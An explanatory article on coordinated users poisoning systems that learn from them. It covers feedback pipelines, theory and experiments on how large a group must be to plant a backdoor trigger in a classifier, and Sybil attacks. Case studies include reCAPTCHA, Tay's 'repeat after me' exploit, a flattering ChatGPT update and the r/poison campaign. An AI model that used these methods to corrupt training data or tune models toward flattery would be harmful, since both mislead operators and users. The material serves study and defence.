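# Coordinated human behaviour as an attack on systems that learn from their users

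## How user behaviour becomes training data

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. It contains numbers called weights, often billions of them, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the examples. For many products, the examples come from customers. Music services train on listeners' playlists, chatbot companies on people's ratings of answers, and some makers of driver-assistance software on recordings of their customers' driving.

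Each person's contribution is normally tiny, and millions of contributions push the system in different directions. But if several hundred drivers agreed to brake at the same empty junction every morning, their recordings might teach a driving model to brake there too. A *coordinated group* is a set of users who agree to change their behaviour in the same way in order to change what a system learns. Some scholars regard this as a fair way to bargain with a company. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, imagine job applicants who all put the same formatting tag in their résumés so that an automated screening program learns to associate the tag with a skill in demand. The company running the program might well call this an attack. Whether the tactic works depends on what happens to an action after the user has performed it.

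### Five steps from an action to the weights

The product logs what users do. The operator then selects which records to train on and decides how heavily each kind counts. Training changes the model's weights, and the operator releases the changed model to users.

Meta has published most of the steps by which one user action, a heart reaction, becomes training data. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to add a heart emoji, and about one message in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of one million examples built from this traffic. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the chatbot's answer, and a 1 if the answer received a heart or a 0 if it didn't. The team tried filtering out cases that penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, but saw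 little benefit and did no major filtering, so adversarial examples stayed in the dataset.

The team's weighting step raised hearts from 0.1% of the traffic to 10% of the dataset, so each heart counted roughly a hundred times as much relative to the messages without one. The million examples therefore included about 100,000 positive ones, and a group that supplied 1,000 of those would account for 1% of the model's examples of what people love.

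A smaller model first learned to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart. The main model then wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, the smaller model scored them, and training moved the main model towards the answer selected using those scores. Separate models scored answers for helpfulness and safety in the same way, each on its own prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively. Han and colleagues also recommend using the heart predictor, alongside other checks, to decide which new models to release. Coordinated hearts could therefore affect both a model's training and the test used to decide on its release.

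This is a case of *preference tuning*, which adjusts a language model to give more of the answers people rated well and fewer of those they rated badly. Meta's users gave hearts to warm replies, and the tuned chatbot became noticeably more bubbly. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT can be used in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update in April 2025 added these ratings to the other signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI decides how much the ratings count against those other signals.

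A playlist edit takes a different route. Listeners on the streaming service Deezer can add, remove or reorder songs at any time. Bendada, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Framework for Automatic Playlist Continuation on Music Streaming Services*, explain that the operator can let such events pile up and retrain on a schedule, for instance once a day. One Deezer model, which *Track Mix Generation on Music Streaming Services using Transformers* (2023) describes, starts by counting how often two songs appear in the same playlist or list of favourites. It compares that count with what chance would produce, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

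PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) · p(b) ) ]

Here p(a) is the fraction of playlists that contain song a, and p(a, b) is the fraction that contain both songs. Suppose that, among a million playlists, an obscure song is in 10 and a hit is in 10,000. By chance alone, the two would appear together in 0.1 playlists. If fans get both songs into five of the same playlists, the pair appears together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and the score is the logarithm of that ratio. The model compresses these scores into a list of numbers for each song, and when a listener picks a starting song, the service looks for its nearest neighbours. Moving a song up or down within a playlist doesn't change the counts, so it can matter only to models that treat a playlist as an ordered sequence, which Bendada and colleagues include in their framework.

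For driving, the useful record is a *demonstration*, a log of a situation and what a person did in it, used as an example to imitate. A clip of a wet crossing, with the driver's speed and braking, would be one. Most braking never becomes a demonstration. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* says that the company collects clips for "fleet learning" only from owners who opt in, limits each clip to 30 seconds, and will not link clips to the driver or the car. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* adds that the company collects them only in limited scenarios, so a driver who brakes oddly cannot count on a recording leaving the car.

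The training step is clearest in *behaviour cloning*, where a model learns by supervised learning to predict the action a person took in each situation. If most drivers in the data slow to 30 km/h at a school gate, the model learns to output something near 30 there. In *Article 39*, a safety case for European approval, Tesla describes its driving network as learning to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, used a similarly direct method before *openpilot 0.10*, when its model predicted the path a human would drive in the current scene. With *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai trains a large simulator on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, and a small driving model then learns inside the simulator by copying the actions it proposes. A customer's braking now influences the driving model only through what the simulator learned from it.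 The new model reaches the cars in a software release.

### Who is doing the steering

*Data poisoning* is the security term for changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might relabel photographs of stop signs as speed-limit signs. A *backdoor* is a learned response that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A model with a backdoor might read stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow sticker on them. Both terms apply to attackers with very different capabilities.

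Someone who can edit the dataset, such as a contractor with write access or an intruder in the company's storage, has the most freedom. They can add examples that no user could produce, alter the labels on other people's records and delete records that contradict these changes. However, they may not control the weighting, the training settings or the checks before release. The obvious protection is ordinary computer security that restricts access to the files.

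A coordinated group of real people has no access to the files. Its members control only their own actions, and the interface limits those. A driver, for example, can brake but cannot label someone else's video "brake". The group cannot choose which records the operator selects or how much they count. It also has to persuade its members to keep going. It can plant a trigger only if the interface lets one through, as it would with the résumé tag. Its advantage is that its data are genuine. The hearts come from real customers with real histories, so the operator cannot dismiss them as forgeries.

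One person can imitate such a group with a *Sybil attack*, operating many accounts or devices that the system counts as separate people. For instance, an attacker might register 500 accounts to put a heart on the same chatbot reply. Coordination is perfect because nobody has to be persuaded. The attacker still works through the normal interface, with the same limits on what each account can do, and has to pay for the accounts and make them look regularly used. Operators can make the accounts more expensive, for example by tying them to phone numbers, but this does little against 500 people who each have a phone.

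*Brigading* is an organised burst of votes, reports, ratings or blocks by many accounts, real or fake, for or against one target, such as several hundred forum members giving a game the lowest rating on the same evening. It may be hard to tell from the server logs whether a crowd or a single operator was behind it, but the remedy depends on which it was. A company can delete fake accounts for being fake. With a real crowd, it has to decide whether sincere but organised behaviour should count, and Spotify, for one, tells its listeners that a search result many people interact with is likely to be recommended to others.

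### Live averages and retrained models

Some systems respond to their users without learning anything from them. A simple traffic map, for example, colours a road by the average speed that phones on it reported over the last few minutes. Ten cars at 50 km/h give an average of 50. Ten more phones moving at 5 km/h bring it down to 27.5, and the road turns red. Once those phones leave and their reports drop out of the time window, the average returns to 50. To keep the false jam on the map, the attacker has to keep sending reports.

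A model that retrains on logs does not discard old records by default. A coordinated group's records can enter every later training run until someone removes them, and their effect stays in the weights until new training overwrites it or the operator restores an older model. OpenAI restored an older model after its April 2025 update produced flattering responses, which came from ordinary feedback and other changes rather than an organised campaign. The full rollback took about 24 hours. Restoring old weights does not by itself delete the ratings from the logs, so a later run could use them again.

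One product may contain both kinds of system. Tesla says it uses road-segment data that owners can choose to share for real-time traffic, and uses the video clips for training.

How quickly a system responds to its users is a poor guide to whether they have changed the model itself. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system logs each click or like, matches it to the request that produced it, and trains on the pair. Because most items on a screen get no click, it keeps only a sample of those and corrects for the sampling later. Changed weights reach users within minutes, almost as fast as a traffic map updates. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor turns programmers' reactions into rewards,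 updates all the weights, tests for regressions and releases the new version. In both cases users' actions change the model itself, and the change lasts after they log off.

How long a group's effect on a model lasts after the group stops can partly be worked out mathematically. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) treats retraining as a loop in which a company releases a model, people react to it, and the next model is fitted to the resulting data. Under certain conditions the loop settles on one stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. Here ε measures how strongly people's data react to a change in the model, β how strongly the training signal reacts to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the training objective curves around its best point. If εβ/γ is 0.5, at most about 3% of the displacement is left five rounds after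 the group stops.

That picture is optimistic for the operator, because the theorem assumes that each round uses only fresh data, and its condition on the objective generally fails for large neural networks. A company that trains on an ever-growing archive keeps using the group's records. Other users' reactions can also help the group. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that recommendations can be self-fulfilling, since people are more likely to watch what a service displays prominently. A song that fans have pushed into the recommendations may keep getting plays from other listeners after the fans have lost interest. Traffic predictions tend to be self-defeating, because drivers switch to the road that the map shows as clear and fill it.

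### A small share of everything, a large share of something

The fraction of the training data that the coordinated group controls is its *share*, written α. If P₀ stands for ordinary data and P* for the group's data, the company trains on the mixture αP* + (1 − α)P₀. In a large product, α is very small. Cursor reports that its autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day, so a thousand programmers each making a thousand requests in a day would account for less than 0.25% of that day's traffic.

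A model's behaviour in a given situation depends mainly on the examples that resemble that situation, so α is often the wrong measure of a group's influence. A more useful measure is the *local share*, the group's fraction of the data about one particular situation, song or question. Suppose a carmaker holds a billion clips and a group contributes 200 of them, or one in five million. If only 2,000 clips show a particular rare junction, and the group's 200 are among them, the group supplies 10% of what the model can learn about that junction directly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula for the size a group needs also reflects this, since a group needs few people if its signal rarely occurs in ordinary data.

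A group with a local share of 10% is still far from controlling what a model learns. If the other drivers pass the junction at 50 km/h and the group passes at 20, a model that learns the average speed would pass at 47, and one that learns the most common speed would still pass at 50. Clips from similar junctions elsewhere would dilute the effect further. However, operators often look for rare material. *openpilot 0.11* lists training on carefully chosen examples of rare, informative cases from the fleet as one of the common approaches to automated driving. Selecting clips this way can increase the group's share of the training data.

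Individual songs appear in the data less often than junctions do. Spotify's Million Playlist Dataset, a public research collection, contains more than two million songs, and Bendada and colleagues note that roughly 60% of them appear no more than twice. Someone who added a single playlist containing such a song would account for at least a third of its appearances, at an α of one in a million. Some systems filter out rare items. ByteDance's recommender can ignore an item until it has occurred a minimum number of times, because Liu and colleagues found that a handful of occurrences contributes little to the model's quality. In such a system, a few fans promoting an unknown song would first have to get it over the threshold.

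## How many coordinated users it takes

Fans of an obscure song can supply most of the data about it, but they can't tell from that alone whether the trained model will do what they want. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large a group has to be to succeed. Its theory mainly concerns classifiers, which are systems that assign each input to a category. For example, a classifier might read a résumé and predict the applicant's skills.

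### Group examples against ordinary ones

In the theory, each person supplies one example, consisting of an input and its label. A group making up a share α of these people agrees on a signal, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, and a target label, such as "database administrator". Each member adds the signal to their input and sets its label to the target. The firm then trains on everyone's examples, including the group's.

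The group's success, S(α), is the fraction of people in the whole population for whom the classifier gives the target label when the signal is added to their input. In security terms, the group has planted a backdoor, and anyone who learns the signal that triggers it can use it.

For a classifier that always picks the most common label for an input, Hardt and colleagues prove that

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · ξ · Δ

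ξ is the fraction of ordinary examples that already carry the signal. Multiplying it by (1 − α)/α gives the number of ordinary examples with the signal for each example from the group. Δ measures how much more common another answer is than the target in ordinary data with the signal. If 70% of ordinary résumés with the symbol belong to web developers and 20% to database administrators, the target, the gap is 0.5. Δ is the largest such gap at any input with the signal, so it is at most 1.

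The proof compares the two sets of examples at each input. All the group's examples there have the target label, while among the ordinary ones a rival label is more common than the target by at most Δ. The target is therefore the most common label overall wherever the group's examples outnumber Δ times the ordinary ones. Summing over all inputs with the signal gives the formula.

The table works it out for the least favourable case, Δ = 1.

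| Ordinary examples with the signal | Success guaranteed to a group of 1% | Share that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.1% |

Suppose the firm has a million examples, 10,000 of them from the group. If the signal occurs in 0.01% of ordinary data, only 99 ordinary examples contain it, and the group's local share is 99%. If it occurs in 1%, 9,900 ordinary examples contain it. The group still has a slight majority overall, but the signal appears in many different résumés, and ordinary examples could outnumber the group's in nearly all of them. The formula's guarantee of 1% covers that worst case, so a real group might do much better. It would also do better if the rival label were weaker, and with Δ at 0.2 the guarantee rises to 80%.

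Real classifiers don't reproduce their data perfectly. Let ε now stand for the largest error in the label probabilities the classifier has learned for an input. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) replaces Δ in the bound with ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε). *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) derives a slightly weaker bound, which uses (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) instead. For an error of 0.1 and the rarest signal in the table, the guarantee falls only slightly, from 99.0% to 98.8% under the first bound and 98.5% under the second.

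The definition of the error matters more. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, note that the original proof had a flaw for imperfect classifiers, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in an August 2024 revision. The original definition limited the error across the whole population, so a classifier that was 2% off overall could be wrong about every example from a group making up 1% of the population. The revised definition limits the error at each input separately, which is a stronger assumption about the firm's model.

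In many products, members cannot set their own labels. A job applicant can edit a résumé but not the platform's record of who turned out to be a good database administrator. Only members who already have the target label then add the signal, and the guarantee for a perfect classifier becomes 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) · ξ, where p is the lowest probability of the target label at any input. With α at 1% and ξ at 0.01%, the group is guaranteed at least 91% success if p is 10%, but only 1% if p is 1%. Fans who reorder playlists to promote a song also have no label to edit.

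### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each freelancer had. A randomly chosen fraction of the training résumés represented the group. The researchers inserted a small dash, a symbol that appeared nowhere else in the collection, every 20 words in these résumés. After training, they put the dash into all 4,783 test résumés and counted how often the model predicted the target skill. They repeated this for different group sizes and settings, training more than 2,000 models.

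When the group could change both text and labels, it succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés in the target category. That was about 1% of all the training data when the target category was database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers, or from a few hundred résumés to more than a thousand. Even then, the model reliably included the target skill in its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

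The theory suggests that this happens because most résumés point clearly to some other skill, which makes p very small. When Hardt and colleagues replaced a small fraction of the labels with random ones, every résumé had some chance of carrying the target label, and the text-only group became much better at controlling the top prediction. Spacing the dashes anywhere from 10 to 50 words apart made little difference, which also fits the theory, since the dash is equally rare at each spacing.

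The theory fits less well for very small groups. The dash never occurs in ordinary résumés, so ξ is zero and the formula guarantees complete success even for a group of one. But in the experiment, success rose with group size along an S-shaped curve. A neural network learns a pattern only after several exposures to it, and the groups did worse when the researchers trained the model for fewer passes over the data. A percentage measured on 25,000 résumés may therefore not apply to a dataset of a billion. Experiments on chatbot ratings also suggest that absolute numbers matter.

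The members in this experiment followed their instructions perfectly. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé task with some members using the wrong symbol or putting it in the wrong places. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group of 0.25% in which one member in ten made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which four in ten made them. The larger group had more correct résumés, 0.3% of the data against 0.225%, so the mistakes themselves must have lowered its success. An organiser with limited time may gain more from checking members' work than from recruiting.

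### Privacy protection as a brake

A firm can make the group's task harder without trying to detect the group, by training with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result. The firm usually computes how each example would change the model's weights, caps the size of that change, averages the capped changes over a batch and adds random noise.

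Solanki and colleagues extended a part of Hardt and colleagues' theory that treats training as a series of small steps. The group wants the model to reach a particular set of weights, so at each step it supplies data that cancel the pull of the ordinary examples and add a pull towards the target. Without noise, the remaining distance shrinks by a fixed percentage per step, and that percentage is higher for a larger group. If a group closes 1% of the remaining distance at each step, less than 1% of the original distance is left after 500 steps. A group half the size would still have about 8% left. The cap weakens the group's pull, and the noise keeps moving the weights away from the target, so some distance remains however long training lasts. The calculation favours the group by assuming that members can choose new data at every step, which someone who uploads one résumé can't do.

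In their experiments, Solanki and colleagues used the more common method of planting a signal and changing the label. They trained classifiers on the same résumés, handwritten digits, colour photographs and bank-marketing records, with privacy budgets from 1 to 15, where a smaller number means stricter protection. On all four datasets, stricter privacy raised the critical mass, the smallest group that achieved nearly complete success. It also made the firm's own model less accurate, and the researchers conclude that a firm couldn't block a sizeable group this way without making its model uncompetitive.

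Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect training, which helps explain why it hinders a coordinated group but doesn't stop it. With a privacy budget of 1, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any training result by at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny chance of failure. For 100 records, the limit is about 2.7 to the power of 100, which is too large to constrain the group in practice. Its members may still want the privacy protection, since Solanki and colleagues point out that weaker privacy makes them easier to identify.

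### What a group can know in advance

Organisers usually can't see ξ or Δ, because the firm holds the data. Gauthier and colleagues show how members can pool their own unaltered records to estimate how common the signal is and which labels go with it. The calculation then subtracts a margin for sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group 100 times as large has a margin a tenth as wide.

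In a simulation of a platform with a million car evaluations, a group campaigned against certain SUVs. The calculation called for about 10% of all users to make the classifier rate those cars "Poor", but just under 5% was enough in the simulation. When the group only wanted to stop the classifier from rating them "Excellent", the calculation again called for about 10%, but about 3% was enough. Even when the group's target was the rating the cars already had, the method couldn't guarantee success for a small group, because its members had too little data to be sure of it.

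A group that makes up a given percentage of users has more members on a larger platform, so it can make better estimates. Gauthier and colleagues infer that larger platforms may be more exposed. For planting a signal, however, this result concerns what the group can guarantee beforehand, and a smaller group might succeed just as well without having known that it would. Better estimates change the outcome when the group has to choose its tactics from data, for instance when it needs to find the strongest alternative to "Excellent".

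Removing an existing association is often harder than planting a new one. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that a group planting a signal can pick one that nobody uses, while a group removing an association has to outweigh everyone whose data support it. The SUV campaigners had an easier time because "Good" was already the second most common rating for most of those cars.

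### Several groups at once

Other groups may be trying to influence the same model. Battiloro and colleagues (2025) add a penalty to the bound for rivals whose examples carry the same signal with a different label. For two groups of 1% each, with different targets and signals that occur in 0.01% of ordinary data, the bound guarantees each group 99% success if neither uses the other's signal. If a tenth of the rival's examples carry a group's signal, that group's guarantee drops to 89%, and if all of them do, it has no guarantee.

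Groups can interfere with each other by accident. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) ran the résumé task with two groups that could edit text and labels. In some cases, a group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when the other was active. One pair interfered with each other despite choosing different symbols and different target skills. The language model first converts text into units from a fixed vocabulary, and it converted both symbols into the same unit. The groups were therefore attaching conflicting labels to the same signal, and one needed nearly twice the other's participation to win. Groups that used different symbols for the same target did not noticeably hurt each other.

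The 2025 bound treats a group with the same target as harmless but does not count its help. Battiloro and colleagues correct this in the 2026 paper. Suppose four equal groups together control 40% of the data. If they plant the same signal with the same label, they count as a single group of 40%. If their signals are unrelated, each counts as 10%. If they attach different labels to the same signal, they can invalidate one another's guarantees.

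A simulation with 500,000 records, which represented neighbourhoods asking a city for climate measures, showed the same pattern. The average guaranteed success was 0.97 when four groups of similar size wanted the same measure and close to zero when they wanted different ones. It was only 0.25 when they wanted the same measure but one group had most of the members. Much of that drop occurs because the average gives each group equal weight and the three small groups had too few members to guarantee themselves any success.

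Guaranteeing success can take many users. In another simulation, with two million records and two groups with conflicting targets, one group needed 31,000 to 36,000 members to guarantee just 10% success. Battiloro and colleagues also compared their guarantees with the results of classifiers they trained on simulated records and US census data. Success was at least as high as the guarantee in 118 of 120 comparisons. This is weaker support than the count suggests, because in 17 of the 60 set-ups the formula guaranteed no success, so any result would have met the guarantee.

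### Why anyone would join

People who stay out of a group can often enjoy its results. Once a résumé classifier has learned to link the dash with database skills, any applicant can add a dash. Economists call this free-riding, and Hardt and colleagues include it in a simple model. Joining costs c, members receive a benefit equal to the success rate S(α), and outsiders receive a fraction q of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile when

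S(α) > c / (1 − q)

If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people have a reason to join once the success rate passes 40%, and the group then sustains itself. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible for a group of any size. A trigger that anyone can copy is close to the second case, unless the members keep it secret.

Below the threshold, somebody has to pay or persuade people to join. A rare signal also reduces the number of people needed at this stage. In the example with a 40% threshold, the bound for Δ = 1 gives a starting group of about 170 people in a million if the signal occurs in 0.01% of ordinary data, and about 16,000 if it occurs in 1%. The benefit also depends on what the firm does with its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner calculate that if promotion by a platform adds €100 to a seller's revenue,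 a group with a success rate of 80% gains at least €80 per member on average, provided the signal doesn't put customers off.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The theory treats a group's members as a random sample of all users. Gauthier and colleagues observe that people who campaign against SUVs probably have fewer SUVs in their data than other people. Such a group would misjudge the competition if it relied on its own records. A group's examples could also be too alike. If only database administrators put the dash in their résumés, the model may never learn what a dash means in a graphic designer's résumé. In the 2026 paper, Battiloro and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold for unrepresentative groups after a deduction proportional to the difference between members and other users.

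The theory also assumes that the firm trains on everything it receives. Filters that drop rare items, as ByteDance's recommender can, especially hurt small groups, because small groups depend on a rare signal. If a firm deleted unusual symbols from résumés before training, it would remove the dash, and the group would have to switch to a more common signal, such as an ordinary phrase, and recruit more people.

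Finally, the theory assumes that each person supplies exactly one example, but on a real service some people drive, listen or rate far more than others. Because α is a share of the data, a hundred taxi drivers who each record 20 times as much as the average motorist count as 2,000 people, unless the firm limits how many examples it takes from each car.

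## Four public campaigns: reCAPTCHA, Tay, Google Translate and r/poison

Ordinary users have tried to corrupt a learning system, or been suspected of trying, at least four times since 2009. The earliest case, an attack on the reCAPTCHA service, is the only one in which the operator published enough detail to calculate what the users could have achieved.

### One wrong word for every scan

In April 2009, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, were rigging *Time* magazine's online poll for the world's most influential person. They wanted 4chan's founder, known as moot, to win, and they wanted the first letters of the top 21 names to spell "marblecake, also the game". According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses*, they wrote programs that voted thousands of times a minute. About two weeks before the result, *Time* added reCAPTCHA to the poll, and the programs stopped working.

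reCAPTCHA kept programs out of websites and used its visitors' answers to digitise old books and newspapers. It showed each visitor two distorted words from scanned pages. The system already knew the answer to one of them, the control word. Text-recognition software had failed to read the other, and the visitor's answer helped to transcribe it. Once enough people agreed on an unknown word, it could become a control word for later visitors. The 4chan users therefore planned to type the control word correctly and answer "penis" for every unknown one. If that became the accepted answer for enough images, their programs could type it and start voting again.

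*reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) had described the rules for accepting an answer. The system sent each unknown word to several users, and a user's answer counted as one vote if that user also got the control word right. Guesses from two text-recognition programs counted as half a vote each. An answer needed 2.5 votes, so two people were enough if one of the programs agreed with them, but a planted word that neither program had suggested needed three people.

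The same paper called it infeasible to attack the service by submitting masses of bogus answers, because a program guessing three control words at random would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. That calculation doesn't cover people who can read the control words, as the 4chan users could. Against them, the service had to rely on showing each unknown word to several users at random.

Luis von Ahn, who led reCAPTCHA, told Music Machinery that the group had submitted about 200,000 entries, while the service handled more than 400 million a week. He estimated that the attack needed at least 100 times as many entries to have any effect. The group's total covered every entry its members typed by hand, and many can't have contained the planted word, because members had learned to save time by typing only the control word.

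The group's chances are easy to work out under assumptions that mostly favour it. Suppose that all 200,000 entries contained the planted word and arrived in one week, among exactly 400 million. Suppose also that the service picked users at random and that everyone else typed the right answer. The group's share α is then 1 in 2,000, and the chances that it supplied every answer to a particular word are

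two answers: α² = 1 in 4 million

three answers: α³ = 1 in 8 billion

At three answers per word, 400 million entries cover about 133 million words. The group could expect to supply two of the three answers for about 100 of these words, which isn't enough to corrupt them. The expected number of words for which it supplied all three is 0.017, so it had about one chance in 60 of corrupting even one. When answers disagreed, the service asked more people, which gave the group more chances, but the expected number of corrupted words stays below 0.2.

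The entries didn't arrive evenly, though. At its peak the group cast about 200 votes a minute, 0.5% of the service's traffic at the time. If it had typed everything at that speed, and the service had collected all three answers to each word within the same 17 hours, the group could have expected to corrupt about two words.

Because the planted word needs three votes, the number of wrong words grows much faster than the group. With 20 million entries a week, α would be 5% and about 17,000 words would be transcribed wrongly, a million times as many for 100 times the work. Even that might not have made the voting programs usable again. In the 2008 design, each of the more than 100,000 distinct control words was equally likely to appear, however many images showed it, so a program that always typed the planted word would have passed about once in 100,000 attempts.

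Ben Maurer, the service's chief engineer, added that it had filters for people who always typed offensive answers. A reader of the blog objected that typing "cabbage" would have worked just as well, and Maurer replied that the service had several other filters. Everything known about the attack's failure comes from people who ran the service, but the arithmetic supports their account.

The group gave up on the planted word and voted by hand. About a dozen people did most of the work, some for more than 40 hours, and *Time* published the result with the message intact. In *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, reCAPTCHA's support team replied to Scott C (2009) and quoted one of the attackers as saying that "the only thing that genuinely stumped us was recaptcha".

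The same 200,000 entries were enough to rearrange a poll but far too few to corrupt the transcriptions. Voters chose which candidate to support, so the group could put its votes where it needed them. reCAPTCHA assigned scanned words at random, which kept the group's share of the answers to any one word close to its tiny overall share. Fans promoting an obscure song can concentrate their efforts as the voters did, because they choose the song.

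### Where control questions and repetition work

Control questions catch people who answer carelessly or give wrong answers to everything. They do little against a coordinated group that can recognise them, and the 4chan users had written instructions for telling the two words apart by their appearance. In Maurer's experience, people did this only moderately well. An operator can make control questions harder to recognise by choosing ones that look like all the others. reCAPTCHA did this to some extent, since its control words were also words the software had failed to read.

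Showing the same word to several users requires more tests. In its first year, reCAPTCHA needed 1.2 billion solved tests to transcribe 440 million words, or about 2.7 per word. Its users didn't mind, because they had to pass a test anyway, and the repetition also corrected honest mistakes. In a sample of newspaper articles, the system transcribed 99.1% of words correctly, compared with 83.5% for standard text-recognition software.

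The method works only when most people would answer the question in the same way. A scanned word has one right spelling, but if a chatbot company showed the same reply to several random users, they might sincerely disagree about whether it was good. The method also needs randomly chosen people, and a carmaker can't send random drivers to a junction to check how one customer braked there. It can compare that customer with others who happen to pass, but those drivers choose their own routes, so a group could agree to drive through the same junction.

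### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote like an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages and praised Hitler. Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, and that failing to prepare for it was a critical oversight by the company. Lee did not say what the vulnerability was or how many people had exploited it.

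Anyone could see that if a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever came next. The Verge reported at the time that many of the worst messages were such copies. Copying a sentence requires no learning, so a chatbot whose weights never changed could have done the same.

Some of Tay's offensive replies were not simply copied from users' messages. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. The attackers may have taught it to talk like that, but Microsoft had also built Tay partly from public data, which could have contained similar remarks. Tay also called feminism a cancer in one message and said it loved feminism in another, which suggests that its replies depended heavily on the person it was talking to.

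There are reasons to think Tay could learn. Microsoft advertised it as getting smarter the more people chatted with it, and Lee wrote that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people. It might, for example, have stored users' phrases and reused them with strangers. Showing this would have required asking Tay the same neutral questions from new accounts before and after the campaign. Microsoft published neither such a comparison nor the conversation logs. The public evidence establishes only that users got Tay to post terrible things, although people often cite it as a case of data poisoning.

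### "Sad" becomes "happy"

In June 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, users noticed that Google Translate rendered the English sentence "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" in Chinese with "happy" in place of "sad". Agence France-Presse reporters got the same mistranslation on the morning of 14 June, according to the agency's report in Hong Kong Free Press (2019). They found that some other combinations of countries or territories also produced the error. An hour later the translation was correct.

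Google Translate let users suggest better translations. Commenters on *Google Translate sabotage* (2019), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, proposed that people had submitted false corrections or put false translations on web pages that Google collected. One thought that a single false correction would have no effect, but that repeated ones probably would. Another doubted that anyone outside Google could have done it.

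Google's spokesman told the news agency that the system used patterns from millions of existing translations, and that it could make unintentional mistakes such as "translating a negative to a positive". The linguist Mark Liberman suggested on Language Log how this could happen. A translation system scores possible output on how well it matches the original and how closely it resembles text the system has seen in the target language. Suppose "sad" scores 20 times as high as "happy" as a match for the English word, but "happy" appears 50 times as often as "sad" in Chinese sentences of this form. If the system weighs the two equally, "happy" wins by 2.5 to 1. Modern systems don't calculate this in two separate steps, but they can have the same bias towards familiar sentences.

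Liberman's explanation doesn't require a campaign, and it fits the news agency's finding that the error also occurred with other place names. That finding doesn't rule out a campaign, because a model trained on false corrections about Hong Kong might apply the same pattern elsewhere. The timing is only weak evidence of a campaign, because in a week of political violence people would have been more likely to notice and share a mistake about Hong Kong than the same mistake about an ordinary subject.

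The quick repair doesn't show what caused the error, since Google could have corrected the phrase by hand in any case. Google's statement described a general type of mistake without explaining this one, and nobody appears to have publicly established the cause since. No one has produced a campaign plan, a participant or a record of the suggestions.

### r/poison and the president's rabies

Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai, or r/poison for short, post absurd falsehoods and treat them as true, hoping that AI companies will feed them to their models. They have never hidden what they are doing. The forum dates from January 2026. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* put its membership at 45,000 in June, and Gray's *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) put it at 46,000 in August. Those figures count subscribers, and probably far fewer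 people post.

Tom's Guide describes the aim as exposing how readily AI models present falsehoods as facts. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a more ambitious goal in the wider movement, to make future models unreliable enough to be less useful. That goal would require the posts to affect training.

One of the forum's favourite stories was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo began giving users the answer that President Trump had caught the disease from Vance and died on 7 June. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traced the answer partly to the forum's campaign and partly to the AI's tendency to make false connections between sources.

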